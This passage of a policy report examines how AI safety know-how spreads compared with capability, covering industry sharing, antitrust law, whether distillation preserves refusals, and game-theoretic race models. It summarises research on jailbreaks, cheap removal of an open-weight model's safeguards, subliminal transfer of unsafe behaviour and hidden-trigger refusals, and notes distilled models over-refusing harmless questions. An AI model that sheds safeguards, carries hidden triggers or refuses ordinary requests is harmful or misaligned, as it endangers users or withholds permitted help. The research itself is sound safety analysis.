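A developer's safeguards can also depend on what its rivals do. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Under such a rule, one company's failure to adopt a safeguard can lead another to drop it.

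### Sharing among the leading developers

Some safety know-how is too sensitive to publish, but companies could still share it privately. The Frontier Model Forum is the main body set up for this. Its members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March of that year, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to use it to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities.

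*On closed-door AI safety research* points out that this agreement, as publicly described, does not appear to cover solutions. A company might warn the others that its model had begun to act on its own, but not tell them how it dealt with the problem. It is also unclear how binding the agreement is. Felstead found very few public details about how members share information, so outsiders can't judge whether the agreement has made any model safer.

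All six Forum members are American. If the Forum works well, it makes safety know-how less local to each company but does little to spread it to other countries. Chinese developers would still depend on what the members publish.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may also create a more ambitious body, which would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed an organisation like FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration.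 They now hope to start the body without federal oversight by early 2027, as The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported.

Common standards would turn some of the leaders' tacit knowledge about testing into written rules that followers could read. It is unclear whether followers would obey them, since nobody has yet explained what powers the new body would have.

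### Competition law

American companies say that antitrust (competition) law makes them wary of working together on safety. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. As Felstead explains, courts treat agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output as illegal in nearly all cases, whatever the motive. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

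Felstead thinks most joint safety work would probably pass this test, including testing each other's models and sharing incident reports. The legal risk is greater if companies also reveal their prices or release dates. It is greatest if they agree to pause development, because a court could see that as an agreement to limit output. A company that pauses on its own avoids this risk because it has made no agreement, as does one that pauses because the law requires it.

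Schnabel and Crane (2026) argue in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* that uncertainty about antitrust law can discourage even lawful cooperation. In December 2024, the federal antitrust agencies withdrew guidelines that had told competitors how they would judge joint projects. New guidelines would help, but they wouldn't stop private lawsuits, in which plaintiffs can normally claim three times their actual damages. Felstead suggests building on two existing laws. One ensures that courts judge joint research by the rule of reason and lets companies that register a project limit any damages to the actual loss. The other, from 2015, exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats.

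In July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which would create an antitrust exemption for sharing information about the risks of frontier models. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation, a company could use the exemption as a defence in court but would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only for security. Price-fixing would remain illegal. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill.

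By the autumn, the argument was mostly about a much broader request. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption that would let them slow development together. The administration's term, "moat-digging", implies that the companies wanted to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety rules and an exemption.

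Developers that coordinate face legal risk, whatever their motives. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a suit filed that September alleging that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development and may have harmed paying subscribers.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of unnamed antitrust experts how competition law should treat an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities for safety's sake. Most rejected an exemption, but many would welcome guidance, such as a quick official opinion on a specific plan. One warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that hurt competition. Another doubted that courts may excuse harm to competition because of a safety benefit, and cited a Supreme Court ruling against a professional society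 of engineers.

Most of these objections concern a joint slowdown and have much less force against sharing a safety method. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. A developer can also share a method with its rivals by publishing it, which requires no agreement. Competition law therefore cannot explain why DeepSeek's models were so easy to jailbreak, or why Meta took 17 months to publish a framework. It matters most for knowledge that would be dangerous to publish, such as a new way to defeat safeguards that many models share.

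The Schiff and Banks bill would also affect capability know-how. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff, in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), presents it first as a way to fight distillation by foreign adversaries and then as a way to address other risks. American developers could share information about suspicious accounts and about dangerous behaviour in their models. If the bill worked as intended, safety know-how would spread faster among American companies, while Chinese followers would find it harder to get capability know-how and would probably gain little safety know-how.

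## Whether safe behaviour survives when a model is copied

A developer that ignores every published safety method could still get a fairly safe model by distilling one that is already safe. But when Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude, it argued that models built this way are "unlikely to retain" the original's safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum also warned that distilled models keep strong coding abilities but learn "little, if any, of the safety training" of the original. Neither supported this with an experiment, and Anthropic and the Forum's other members sell the models that others copy.

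Several research teams have since tested parts of Anthropic's claim. A student model can become unsafe either by failing to learn the teacher's refusals or by losing refusals of its own. The claim is about whether the student learns the teacher's refusals, but many of the experiments measure whether it loses its own, so their results are easy to misread.

### Why refusals might not pass to the student

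The copier chooses which questions to ask the original model. According to Anthropic, the companies mostly wanted Claude's skill at coding, using tools and reasoning through long tasks. A model seldom has reason to refuse a programming question, so the answers contain few refusals for the student model to learn from. If Claude does refuse, the copier will probably discard the refusal along with other bad answers, because it doesn't help the student learn to program.

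A model can still learn a lot from material that contains no refusals. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small Llama model on reasoning written by GPT, Claude and Gemini models. The Llama model's score on a set of school maths problems rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%. Training on questions and answers without the reasoning raised the score to only 3%.

The filters that companies run alongside a model are separate programs, so a student trained on the model's answers doesn't acquire them.

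Developers copying a model can also prompt it for restrained answers to train on. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had Claude write politically acceptable replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train DeepSeek's own models to avoid those subjects. So distillation can pass on a reluctance to discuss certain subjects, but the copier chooses which ones.

### Traits that nobody selected

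Students can learn more than the copier selects, contrary to what the argument so far assumes. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues had a teacher model that liked owls write sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to like owls too. The later journal version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, reports that broadly harmful behaviour can spread in the same way. A student trained on Claude's answers about programming might likewise pick up some of Claude's caution.

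The effect is much weaker between different models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether small models passed on a preference for a particular animal. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students clearly picked up the preference, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two had started from different parameters and read their training data in a different order, 19% did, typically by less than one point. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between two model families. A Chinese developer that trains its own model on Claude's answers also has a different teacher and student, so the owl experiment gives it little reason to expect its model to pick up Claude's caution.

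Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, came closer to that situation. They made two versions of a Qwen model that differed in how willing they were to risk harming people to meet a business goal. Both versions answered the same science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen trained student models from several families on the correct answers. None of this material contained a harmful request or a refusal. In later tests, a Granite model avoided the harmful option 52% of the time if it had learned from the more cautious version and 28% if it had learned from the other. Having a third model reword the answers did not remove the difference.

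The students did not differ consistently in how often they refused harmful requests, but this is weak evidence for Anthropic's claim because the two teachers hardly differed either (they complied with 5.0% and 5.5% of requests on one test). The effect was weaker when the teachers were Mistral models.

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) is a better test of refusals. Its teacher models refused almost every request that contained a hidden trigger. Student models trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this behaviour, while those trained on the teachers' probabilities for every possible next word could inherit much more. Safety refusals are also conditional, since a model should refuse some requests and answer the rest, and customers of a closed model see only its text. The results therefore support Anthropic's position, although a hidden trigger is more artificial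 than a dangerous request.

A student model can also become less safe by picking up traits that nobody chose to copy. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), agents learned unsafe habits from a teacher even though the researchers had filtered the training data. The habits became 34 percentage points more common in one setting and 20 points more common in another. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) trained students on a Qwen model's answers to harmless prompts. The intact teacher complied with 4% of harmful requests, and its student complied with 6%. When the researchers weakened the teacher until it complied with 92%, its student complied with 60%.

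The students of intact teachers stayed safe in that experiment, but they may not have learned safe behaviour from their teachers. They had already had safety training before the experiment, and 1,000 harmless examples did little to undo it.

### When harmless training weakens refusals

More training can do more damage to safe behaviour. In September 2026, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, trained student models on about 15,000 harmless instructions. Each student learned partly from the reference answers and partly from the output probabilities of a larger model in its own family. The table shows how often these students, and others trained on the same instructions without a teacher, complied with harmful requests on two tests.

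| Student | Test | Before | Trained without a teacher | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% |

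Distillation made every student less safe on both tests, but in three of the six rows, training without a teacher reduced safety slightly more. Much of the loss seems to come from further training of any kind, and only the Llama result on HarmBench is strong evidence that the teacher contributed. These results compare each student with its own earlier version, so they can't show how much of the teacher's caution a student would learn if it started with none.

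That is probably the more common case among developers who distil a rival's model, because they usually start from a model of their own that has had no safety training yet. It also affects how to read a June 2026 comparison by Kini, Reddy and colleagues, *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, which covers three ways of turning an ordinary chat model into a reasoning model: distillation, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on written-out reasoning. (The line between the first and the last is blurry, because the written-out reasoning often comes from a stronger model too.)

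Distillation did best on privacy. When examples in the prompt encouraged the models to reveal personal details, the ordinary chat models did so 97% of the time, the fine-tuned models 88% and the distilled models 50%. But distillation raised the rate of stereotyped answers to neutral prompts from 4.9% to 10.5%. Reinforcement learning raised it to 14.4%, while fine-tuning left it about the same. The distilled models also refused 32% of harmless questions about ethics, compared with 0.5% for the chat models.

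The largest change was in resistance to harmful requests, which was 80% for the chat models and 20% for their distilled counterparts. Distillation may not explain all of this drop, because at least one of the distilled models, a small one from DeepSeek, started from a Qwen mathematics model and not from the chat model that Kini and colleagues compared it with. The DeepSeek model may never have had the safeguards it appears to have lost. The result for users is the same, but in that case the developer would need to add safety training rather than preserve it.

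### Distilling safety on purpose

If students become unsafe because nobody teaches them to refuse, training them on a safe model's refusals should help. In February, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They sent about 28,000 unsafe prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained three open-weight students on its responses. They then tested the students on 3,150 other prompts. On these, o1-mini itself gave unsafe answers only 3.1% of the time, and the table shows the students' rates.

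| Student | Before | Trained on all responses | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

All three students gave more unsafe answers after learning from the safer model, although the increase for Llama was small enough to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues traced part of the problem to the third of o1-mini's responses that carefully discussed a sensitive subject instead of simply refusing, for example by explaining a controversial piece of history. A skilled model can do that safely, but the students seem to have learned to engage with such subjects without learning where to stop. Without these responses in the training data, two students became safer than they were at the start. All three still got worse at maths, which would deter a developer that cares mainly about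 capability.

A safer teacher does not always produce a safer student either. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, used seven teachers and six students, training the students on the teachers' reasoning about safety rules, a version of OpenAI's deliberative alignment. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers, but their students were not reliably safer. The largest student also lost about half its score on general tests after learning from the smallest teacher.

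The method was still useful. An automated attack succeeded on 18% of requests to a Qwen student, compared with 68% for the same model without this training. For a smaller Llama student, the rate fell only from 88% to 68%. Pathmanathan and Huang found that the remaining unsafe answers resembled those of the student's original model, which suggests that the training had not fully replaced the earlier behaviour. When a student answered a request unsafely, it often answered safely on most of its other attempts. Choosing the attempt least like the original model reduced successful attacks by 28% to 35% on average, depending on the test.

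Anthropic's claim is therefore probably right for a developer that copies coding and reasoning and does no safety work of its own. It is too strong if it means that distilled models can't be safe, because a developer can deliberately distil some safe behaviour or add it afterwards. Nobody has published a test on the scale of the alleged campaigns, and the largest student models in the February and April studies had only 14 billion parameters. DeepSeek's models are easy to jailbreak, which fits Anthropic's claim but would also be expected if DeepSeek had distilled nothing and put little effort into safety.

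### Safe behaviour without safety know-how

A developer that copies another model's refusals, even perfectly, doesn't learn how to produce them. The refusals don't show what principles the original developer wrote down, what tests it ran, or which training methods it tried and dropped. Suppose a follower copies a leader's refusals to help with weapons, and its next model is good at finding security flaws in software. The copied refusals don't cover this new ability. The follower's staff must work out which requests are dangerous, train the model to refuse them, and check that it still helps people repair their own systems. Otherwise they must wait for a leader to do this and copy its model's answers again.

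Tang and Yen give a good example of what such staff need to know. They tried to make their distilled students safer with two standard methods, using the same safety prompts for both. One Granite student had initially complied with 9% of harmful requests. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, it complied with about 65%. After preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, it complied with 0.5%. A team that picked the wrong method and didn't test the result could sincerely believe it had made its model safe.

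The other experiments hold similar lessons. Zhang and colleagues got opposite results from the same teacher depending on which responses they kept. Budathoki and colleagues found that formatting the training examples as plain text instead of as a conversation reduced Gemma's compliance with harmful requests on SORRY-Bench from 51% to 19%, but also made the student less useful. These lessons are now public, so any follower can use them, but a developer that never measures refusals after training can't tell that it needs them.

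A model's answers could reveal some safety know-how. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so that the grades could guide its own model's training. A developer could also get a rough written account of the leader's standards by asking the leader's model to explain how it grades harmful answers. Anthropic did not report any of the companies doing this. As the companies reportedly used it, distillation moved capability across borders but left most safety know-how where it was, which would lower b_C more than b_S.

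### Open-weight models

A downloaded copy of an open-weight model is exact, so it keeps any refusals the developer trained into the model. The copy does not include any filters the developer runs on its own service, so the new holder has to set up filters separately. The holder usually learns little about how the developer produced the refusals.

Anyone who holds a copy of a model's parameters can change them, and may weaken the model's safeguards without meaning to. All the student models in the September study were open-weight, and harmless training was enough to make them comply with harmful requests more often. A hospital that adapted such a model to summarise patients' notes could weaken its safeguards in the same way, and would find out only if it tested for this.

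Others may remove a model's safeguards deliberately. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* summarises an April 2026 study of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 by Yong and colleagues. They found that K2.5 refused fewer requests related to weapons of mass destruction than GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and they could remove its safeguards cheaply with little apparent loss of ability. This is a second-hand account of one model, but it is consistent with the other evidence that further training easily undoes refusals.

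Careful developers can also use access to a model's parameters to make it safer. The two students that improved in the February study were open-weight models from Meta and Alibaba. *SafeSteer* (2026) transferred safety features from a teacher that refused nearly everything, and its students still answered harmless requests. Developers can also see an open-weight teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, and in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, training on these probabilities transferred refusals much better than training on text did. A student distilled from an open-weight model may therefore inherit more of its teacher's refusal behaviour than one distilled from a closed model, provided that the teacher refuses harmful requests in the first place.

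A company that finds a weakness in its closed model can correct it for every customer at once. If the model's weights are open, the company can publish a safer version, but people who downloaded the old one can keep using it. Anthropic warned that the danger multiplies if a company distils a closed model and then releases the result openly. The developer of the original safeguards then controls neither the copy nor corrections to it.

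## What happens in a race when the two kinds of know-how spread at different speeds

A follower that has copied a leader's capability but not its safeguards stays dangerous until it gets safeguards. Simple arithmetic can illustrate how long that could take, though it does not come from any of the published models discussed below.

Suppose a leader's model gains a dangerous ability at month 0, and the leader finds a working safeguard at month m. A follower's model gains the same ability C months after the leader's, and the follower starts using the safeguard S months after the leader found it. The follower then runs the dangerous model unprotected for

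m + S − C months,

or not at all if the result is negative.

With m = 6 and C = 4, the follower gets the ability at month 4. If S = 2, it gets the safeguard at month 8 and is unprotected for 4 months. If S = 12, it gets the safeguard at month 18 and is unprotected for 14 months. The leader is unprotected for 6 months either way, so the follower is unprotected for less time than the leader when S is less than C and for more time when S is greater than C.

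A short safety lag does not by itself protect the follower. Even if the follower adopted the safeguard on the day the leader found it, its model would already have been unprotected for two months. To avoid this gap, the follower needs the safeguard by the time its model gains the ability. If the leader had the safeguard two months before its own model gained the ability (m = −2), the follower could take six months to adopt it and never run an unprotected model.

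In 2026, C was roughly six months for general capability. Nobody has measured S, but the other leading developers published safety frameworks 3 to 17 months after Anthropic did. If safeguards take about as long to spread and m is 6, a follower six months behind would be unprotected for 3 to 17 months.

Risk also grows with the number of followers. If each unprotected month carries an independent 1% chance of disaster, one follower's risk is 4% when it is unprotected for 4 months and 13% when it is unprotected for 14. With ten such followers, the chance of at least one disaster is 33% if each is unprotected for 4 months and 76% if each is unprotected for 14.

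This arithmetic treats m, C and S as given. In a real race, developers choose how fast to go, and a slower leader gives safety researchers more time, which lowers m. The speed developers choose depends partly on how much of their know-how reaches their rivals.

### Why developers race when all would gain from slowing

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI outperforms the best human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research, devotes 5% to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

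The monthly hazard, or rate of catastrophe, at each developer is

(danger of having the model + danger of advancing quickly) × e^(−safety knowledge).

Safety knowledge grows by 0.086 a month, so a year of safety research cuts the hazard at any given capability and speed to about 36% of what it would have been. A developer that goes slower reaches each dangerous level with more safety knowledge, but also spends more months there. With Gan's numbers, the extra knowledge affects the risk more than the extra months do.

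A catastrophe at any of the three developers ruins them all. If there is no catastrophe, one of them wins a commercial prize worth half the industry's value. Finishing one year before a rival multiplies a developer's odds of winning against that rival by 2.5.

Suppose a developer considers taking one month longer. It loses 0.25% to ordinary discounting, plus some of its chance at the prize. In return, the risk of catastrophe falls, but only by the part that comes from its own models, which is a third of the industry's total. Let V be the amount by which total hazard would fall if all the developers took the extra month. Gan shows that a racing developer accepts the delay only if

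V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π.

N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start helps, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, V has to be at least 8.3%. Under a common rule that slowed everyone together, no developer would lose ground to a rival, and they would accept a month's delay if V was at least 0.25%.

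The table shows what this difference does.

| Case | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
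| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The first row is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI. Gan also assumed that racing developers use half their computing power for capability research, then set κ so that this was their best choice. The 69 months is a result that depends on these inputs. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the best common rule puts 0.72% of computing power into capability research, and takeoff would last about 48 months by Gan's formula. If that probability is below about 12%, no value of κ can produce the assumed race.

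The common rule is also so strict that it nearly stops capability research. Takeoff finishes within six years only because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. The calculation leaves out what customers lose by waiting for better models. It also leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone except the developers, and counting that harm would favour going even slower.

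### How publishing capability research could slow the race

Gan then supposes that every developer publishes all its capability findings immediately. The developers share one frontier, so nobody can get ahead, and each has a one-in-three chance of the prize at any speed. Each developer's research also makes its rivals' models more capable and more dangerous, so it can no longer count only its own third of the hazard. In the model, the developers slow to the 69-month pace without any rule requiring it.

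Growth economists usually worry that firms will do too little research if rivals can use all the results. In Gan's model, the same reluctance to do research keeps the developers safe. It would probably be stronger in reality, because real developers have to buy chips and could save money by letting others do the research, while Gan's developers give up nothing they value by doing it themselves.

The earlier arithmetic seems to give the opposite answer because it holds m fixed. With m fixed, a follower is unprotected longest, for m + S months, when capability know-how spreads immediately and C is 0. But if the whole industry slows down enough for safety researchers to find the safeguard before any model has the ability, m is negative, and a follower may have enough time to adopt the safeguard.

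Gan calls full publication an ideal. In practice, developers publish late, which gives them a head start. With Gan's numbers, a four-month head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.35. Developers also keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again. Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, who can read whatever the others publish. A foreign developer that read everything and published nothing would have the shared frontier plus its own secrets, and so a strong reason to race.

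Partial spread could be worse than either extreme. Suppose capability know-how spreads enough to bring a fourth developer to the frontier, but too slowly to make a lead worthless. In Gan's model, the developers then put 95% of their computing power into capability research, the most they can, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 75% to 81%. This assumes that each developer keeps the same computing power and accounts for a smaller share of the hazard when there are more of them. If each one adds a fixed amount of hazard instead, they may devote less to capability research as their number grows, but total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to five.

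Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about the number of firms in a different way. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people.) In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, the firms shift resources from safety to speed because each is more worried about being beaten.

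They also find a critical market size above which firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up arrival, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the market is above or below that size. A published method that makes every chip more productive would probably act much like extra resources, so an efficiency gain that is harmless in a small market might be dangerous in a large one, or the reverse.

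### What rivals know about each other

A developer can know how capable a rival's model is without knowing how to build one like it. This knowledge affects whether rivals can trust each other to slow down, though it is not a spillover in the usual sense.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change how fast they advance capability at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. Whenever the more capable company's models are ahead of safety, both companies risk a disaster that would end all their profits. A company's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β.

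The outcome depends on the hazard the two companies face if they race. If the hazard is below (1−g)(α−β), either company does better by breaking away, so they cannot keep to the speed of safety. If it is above (1−g)α, always racing is a mistake even against a rival that always races, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while to avoid the risk. Between these two values, racing and restraint are both stable, and each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

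For example, let α = 2 and β = 1, with a constant hazard of 0.9 whenever capability is ahead of safety. If g is below 0.1, racing is the only stable outcome. If g is between 0.1 and 0.55, both racing and restraint are stable, and above 0.55 only restraint is. Faster safety progress therefore helps both by letting the companies develop faster without risk and by reducing what a company can gain by breaking away.

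Fudenberg and Koh then let each company hide a new model before releasing it, so a company can build up a lead before its rival finds out and responds. In the example, with g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, their formula implies that restraint can last only if models become visible within about 0.61 units of time (the unit is arbitrary). With g = 0.6, restraint can last no matter how long the companies hide their models. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when safety progress is slow but still fast enough that restraint would be possible without secrecy.

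Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it, and the leading developers generally have stronger models than the ones they sell. Developers could let outsiders know sooner what their internal models can do by reporting scores on standard tests, which would reveal little about how the models were made.

An older model seems to give the opposite result. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can gain speed by giving up safety. The danger increases with the number of teams, and also as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. The results probably differ because of timing. As Fudenberg and Koh point out, teams in the 2016 model make one decision and never revise it. A team that sees a close rival can then only respond by cutting safety.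 If companies can keep changing speed, the same information also lets each one check that the other is holding back, and speed up if it isn't.

AI developers are closer to the second case, since they release several models a year. But the 2016 result could still apply near the end of a race, if a developer believed the next model would decide the race and its rivals would have no time to respond.

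Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager (2023) include the price of computing power, which the other models leave out. In their model, developers buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. When the developers are alike, raising the price improves safety only if performance grows faster with spending than safety does. Export controls and taxes on chips therefore don't necessarily make a race safer.

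### Safety know-how in the race models

None of these models can show directly what happens when safety know-how spreads more slowly than capability know-how. Gan's racing developers never learn about safety from each other, and each one's hazard depends only on its own research. Since they all devote 5% of their computing power to safety and learn at the same rate, they have equal safety knowledge at every date, so none can fall behind on safety in the way the arithmetic describes. Fudenberg and Koh assume the opposite, that both companies benefit immediately from the same safety progress, so S is 0.

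Gan models the effect of making safety research more productive, which roughly stands in for letting developers share their findings. A 25% increase in productivity would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if nobody changed speed. But the developers respond by raising capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, so the probability falls only to 66%. If safety research becomes twice as productive, the probability falls to 32% without the response and 44% with it. The developers speed up because a month's delay removes less danger when there is less danger ahead.

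So faster racing cancels about a quarter to a third of the safety gain, a considerable loss that still leaves most of the gain. This loss depends on developers recognising that the danger has fallen and adjusting their research budgets accordingly, which real companies probably do less precisely than Gan's developers do.

### Who pays for safety research that everyone can use

Once safety know-how exists, it does the most good if it spreads quickly, but fast spread may also lead developers to produce less of it. Suppose a safety method costs 10 to find and is worth 4 to each of five developers. The total benefit is 20, so the method is worth finding. But a developer that expects the others to copy it for free won't do the work, because it would bear a cost of 10 for a benefit of 4. If it could keep the method secret and win extra customers worth 7, its benefit would rise to 11 and it would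 go ahead, but the other four developers would remain unprotected. If all five split the cost, each would pay 2 for a benefit of 4.

Faster spread may therefore lower S while raising m. If the leader takes twelve months longer to find a safeguard, and the safeguard then takes ten months less to reach the follower, the follower is unprotected for two months longer.

The problem is smaller for catastrophes that would hurt every developer. Suppose three developers each account for a third of the hazard, and one of them finds a method that reduces its own part by 30%. Total hazard falls by 10% if it keeps the method to itself and by 30% if the other two adopt it. Sharing therefore triples the reduction in the inventor's own risk, which is a good reason to give the method away. But each developer would still rather have one of the others pay for the research, and nobody pays any of them for protecting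 the public.

Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that start-ups are also under pressure to raise revenue quickly, which leaves little room for work on rare catastrophes. Trout argues that the industry does too little exploratory work, such as looking for ways to build AI that is safe by design, because AI safety research has high upfront costs and spills over easily.

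Trout cites reports of companies rushing their tests for dangerous abilities, OpenAI's decision to disband its team on controlling superhuman AI, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. This evidence fits the theory, but none of it isolates the effect of spillovers. A company in a hurry, for example, would rush its tests even if no rival could learn from them.

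*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much computing power developers devote to safety. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research computing went to safety, based on staff's best-effort labels for a single week. Yoshua Bengio and coauthors have called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence. Nobody knows the right share, and computing power is an imperfect measure of safety research, which also needs people. But if Anthropic, which has one of the best reputations for safety, devotes about 6%, its rivals are unlikely to devote anything close to a third.

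Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, suggests requiring developers to insure against catastrophes. They could all use one insurer, possibly one they own jointly. The insurer would pay for any disaster, so it would have a reason to fund safety research and make every customer use the results. This resembles the five developers splitting the cost of 10. Trout admits that an insurer would not fund speculative new ways of building AI that were irrelevant to its customers' existing products, so governments would still have to pay for much of the exploratory research. Foreign developers outside the scheme could also use its published research without paying for it.

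### Safety work that also advances capability

Developers can more easily decide to adopt a safety method when it also makes their models more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce answers like the ones they prefer. This can teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, and it also teaches the model to follow instructions, which is a large part of what customers pay for. In OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters.

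Trout classes this training as incremental safety work and notes that developers have refined it extensively. They did so without needing regulation. Constitutional AI probably reached DeepSeek because it, too, improves both safety and capability. Methods that do both therefore spread quickly, but they can also help followers build more capable models.

Publishing such a method shortens S, but it may also shorten C for the next dangerous ability. With m = 6, C = 4 and S = 12, a follower is unprotected for 14 months. If publication cuts S to 6 and C to 3, the unprotected period falls to 9 months. If publication cuts S only to 11 but C to 2, the period rises to 15 months. For a given m, publication shortens the unprotected period only if it brings safety forward by more months than it brings capability forward.

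This also complicates regulation. In the companion paper, Gan considers a regulator that decides how one developer must divide its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. The regulator tries to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible while limiting how much customers can lose and how long it can delay each advance.

Early safety research is particularly valuable in this model. If the developer devotes a constant 14.8% of its computing power to safety, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If it starts with more than a third and reduces the share later, the probability falls to 51%, while customers give up the same amount. Safety knowledge gained early protects throughout the later stages. Customers also give up less for early research, because the developer then has less computing power and weaker models.

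Gan then asks how much the regulator loses by choosing a rule before it knows how safety research works. In ten of the 13 possibilities Gan tries, safety research does nothing for capability, and not knowing raises the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points. If safety research might also advance capability, the increase can reach 5.9 points in Gan's main case. Knowing whether safety research advances capability would eliminate this increase, but knowing whether it is unusually unproductive would not reduce it at all.

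When safety research also advances capability, requiring it delays progress less and burdens customers less. A regulator that knew about this side effect could require more safety research, but one that doesn't know has to keep the burden of its rule acceptable in case the side effect is absent. In this model, the main harm from the overlap is that the regulator requires too little safety research.

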